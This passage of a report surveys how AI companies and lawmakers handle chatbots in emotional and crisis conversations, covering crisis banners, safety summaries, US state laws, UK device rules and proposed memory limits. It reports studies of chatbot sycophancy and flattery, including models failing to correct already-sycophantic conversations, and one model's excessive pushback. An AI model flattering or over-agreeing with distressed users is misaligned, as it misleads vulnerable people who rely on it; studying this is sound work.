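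Another change in 2026 lets ChatGPT carry notes about warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls these notes "safety summaries". A separate model writes them when there may be a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or violence, and the company keeps them for a limited time. A request that looks harmless by itself may be dangerous given what the person wrote the day before. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes about the user.

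### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic runs a small AI model on Claude's website that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it finds them, a banner offers helplines from a network covering more than 170 countries. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. In an outside test in March 2026, Claude kept offering crisis resources even when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject (Common Sense Media, 2026).

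Anthropic had less success at stopping sycophancy that had already begun. It gave its models real conversations from the past in which Claude may have been too agreeable and had them write the next reply. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic attributes the differences to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive. OpenAI faced the same trade-off when many users found GPT-5 colder than its predecessor.

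Anthropic changed its training data and reported in 2026 that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance.

*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes changes Google made to Gemini in April 2026, including a panel that lets people in a possible crisis call, text or chat with a hotline with one touch. The panel stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Google also promised hotlines $30 million over three years, which may matter as much as the panel if more people start using the hotlines. For minors, the company has safeguards meant to stop Gemini from acting as a companion, simulating intimacy or expressing needs. The announcement contains no test results, so there is less evidence for judging Google's measures than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

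Most of these measures deal with emergencies. Vecchione and colleagues argue that crisis responses miss harm that builds up over weeks of ordinary conversations, and that companies should be accountable for the design choices and commercial incentives that encourage such conversations. The work on sycophancy and emotional attachment partly addresses these concerns, but the companies still decide for themselves how much is enough.

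### Asking patients about chatbots

Therapists can notice gradual changes that would not trigger a crisis banner, but only if they know a patient uses a chatbot. Most of the Polish adults who had used AI before a medical visit had not told a doctor. Refoua and colleagues urge clinicians to raise the subject themselves, because patients already bring chatbot advice, self-diagnoses and attachments to AI into therapy.

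They also think the answers can be useful in treatment. A therapist may learn what a patient is ashamed of from things the patient told the chatbot but not the therapist, and what the patient misses elsewhere from what they like about its replies. Asking could also reveal why a treatment such as Clara's exposure therapy seems to be failing. The main drawback is that it takes a few minutes of the appointment. A therapist who sounds disapproving could do some harm, though, since many users already feel stigma about confiding in AI.

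For users, Refoua and colleagues offer a checklist with four parts:

- Do I remember that the chatbot's empathy is a simulation?
- Have I removed names and checked whether the company saves the conversation?
- Is this chat replacing one I should have with a friend, partner or therapist?
- Have I verified any diagnosis or medical advice with a reliable human source?

The question about replacing a conversation is probably the most useful, because it concerns something the user can change that evening. The reminder about simulated empathy may help less, since most participants in the British diary study already knew they were talking to a machine.

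### Who falls under California's law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) was an early attempt to regulate this kind of use. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance; video game characters that can discuss only the game; and voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

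The definition depends on what a system can do, not on how a company markets it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all seem to meet it, and people do not use them "only" for productivity. The law firm ZwillGen says the definition is presumably aimed at most general-purpose models. Another firm, Bass, Berry & Sims, notes that a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it is covered unless an exemption applies. The Future of Privacy Forum is less certain in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, because words such as "sustain" leave room for interpretation. A company disputing coverage could also cite a California Legislature analysis of the bill, which contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with products marketed as companions.

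The law requires operators to publish their procedure for handling suicidal thoughts and to disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. At least one maker of a general-purpose chatbot, Anthropic, publishes such a procedure for Claude with a similar warning about minors, though the document does not mention the law.

Even if the law covers ChatGPT, it requires little of the company when the user is an adult. The company must disclose that the chatbot is an AI where this is unclear and have a suicide procedure that includes referrals to crisis services. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must also guard against sexual content and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Many conversations, like most of those in the Belgian survey, would end long before the first reminder.

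From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. These counts will show how often a notice appeared, but not whether anyone called the number provided. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

### Later laws for minors

California went further in September 2026 with Senate Bill 1119, called Adam's Law for Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots, requires safety plans and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law, which OpenAI supported, also requires developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

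The law could affect adults too. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. An adult who refuses to prove their age might therefore face a time limit while distressed at night.

New York's law, signed in October 2026, bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" companion features for under-18s from 1 January 2027. According to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, these include flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. The ban is a more direct response than a three-hourly reminder to the habits that seem to draw people in. But Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For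 example, telling a nervous teenager that her essay is good could be flattery or an accurate opinion.

McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are seeking wording in these laws that would exempt some of their key products. Eight states have used existing consumer protection laws to sue OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults.

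### Medical device rules in the UK

In the UK, a chatbot designed for wellbeing can face stricter rules than one that people use for wellbeing but that was designed for general use. This is because whether a product counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its manufacturer intends it to do. For example, two chatbots might teach the same breathing exercise to a man with panic attacks. If one is offered as a way to relieve anxiety, the regulator may treat it as a medical device, and its maker would have to meet the requirements for one. Those requirements don't apply to the other if its maker offers it for any task and states that it is not for treatment, even if far more people use it for panic attacks.

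*Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* notes that the UK regulator has published guidance on digital mental health devices but has no dedicated route for AI wellbeing products that clearly separates them from medical devices. This gap explains the uncertainty that led Slingshot AI to withdraw Ash. The regulator was still trialling a scheme in July 2026. The United States has a policy for low-risk wellness products, and European Union rules state that software for lifestyle and wellbeing is not a medical device. Slingshot AI would benefit from a similar exemption in the UK.

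It makes sense to focus on intention, because a company that claims its product relieves anxiety should have to show that it does, and regulators could hardly test ChatGPT for every purpose its users find. But the rule also rewards companies for disclaiming a use they know is common. Among the Ash users who answered the survey, more relied mainly on general-purpose chatbots than on professionals after the withdrawal, so the stricter rule may have moved some people to products it doesn't cover.

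### Notices and limits on memory

Shi and colleagues want regulators to address how people's habits change over months. They propose that companies warn new users that conversations may become emotional and may change whom they turn to for support. A chatbot would have to notify users when a conversation shifts from a task to emotional support, and regularly encourage them to share the concern with a friend, relative or professional. In emotional conversations, regulators would limit what a chatbot remembers from earlier chats and stop companies from rewarding engagement. Large platforms would publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use is linked to loneliness or less human contact.

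A notice could have helped Nadia, who never decided to look for emotional support, but it would be hard to time well. Suppose 30 of 1,000 conversations are emotional, close to Anthropic's 2.9%. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would send 27 correct notices and about 49 wrong ones. People who saw mostly mistaken notices would soon ignore them. Many conversations also have no clear point at which they become emotional. Nadia's first request, for example, was already about both an email and her anger.

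A notice might feel like a rebuke to someone with nobody else to talk to and make things worse, as standard crisis messages did for the Reddit user who had been crying to an AI character. Still, a short notice doesn't take away the chatbot's support. A company could test it fairly cheaply by showing it to a random half of users and asking everyone some weeks later whom they had confided in.

Limiting chatbots' memory would take a feature away from users. Shi and colleagues argue that memory builds familiarity and speeds up attachment, which is plausible. OpenAI has also seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly. But the 28-day trial that Shi and colleagues mainly rely on did not compare chatbots with and without memory, so it can't show that a limit would send people back to their friends.

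Limiting what chatbots remember would mostly hurt people without friends to go back to. A woman who confides in Claude about an abusive relative would have to describe the abuse again each time. A limit could also make chatbots less safe, because ChatGPT can't point out that Clara is asking about her door again if it can't remember that she asked yesterday. A strict limit could rule out OpenAI's safety summaries, so lawmakers would need to exempt them.

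A better compromise might be to turn memory off by default in emotional conversations and let adults turn it on. People who had gradually begun confiding in a chatbot would have to decide whether they wanted it to remember them, and those with no other support could still have one that did. Some of the people most at risk of dependence would surely turn memory on too.
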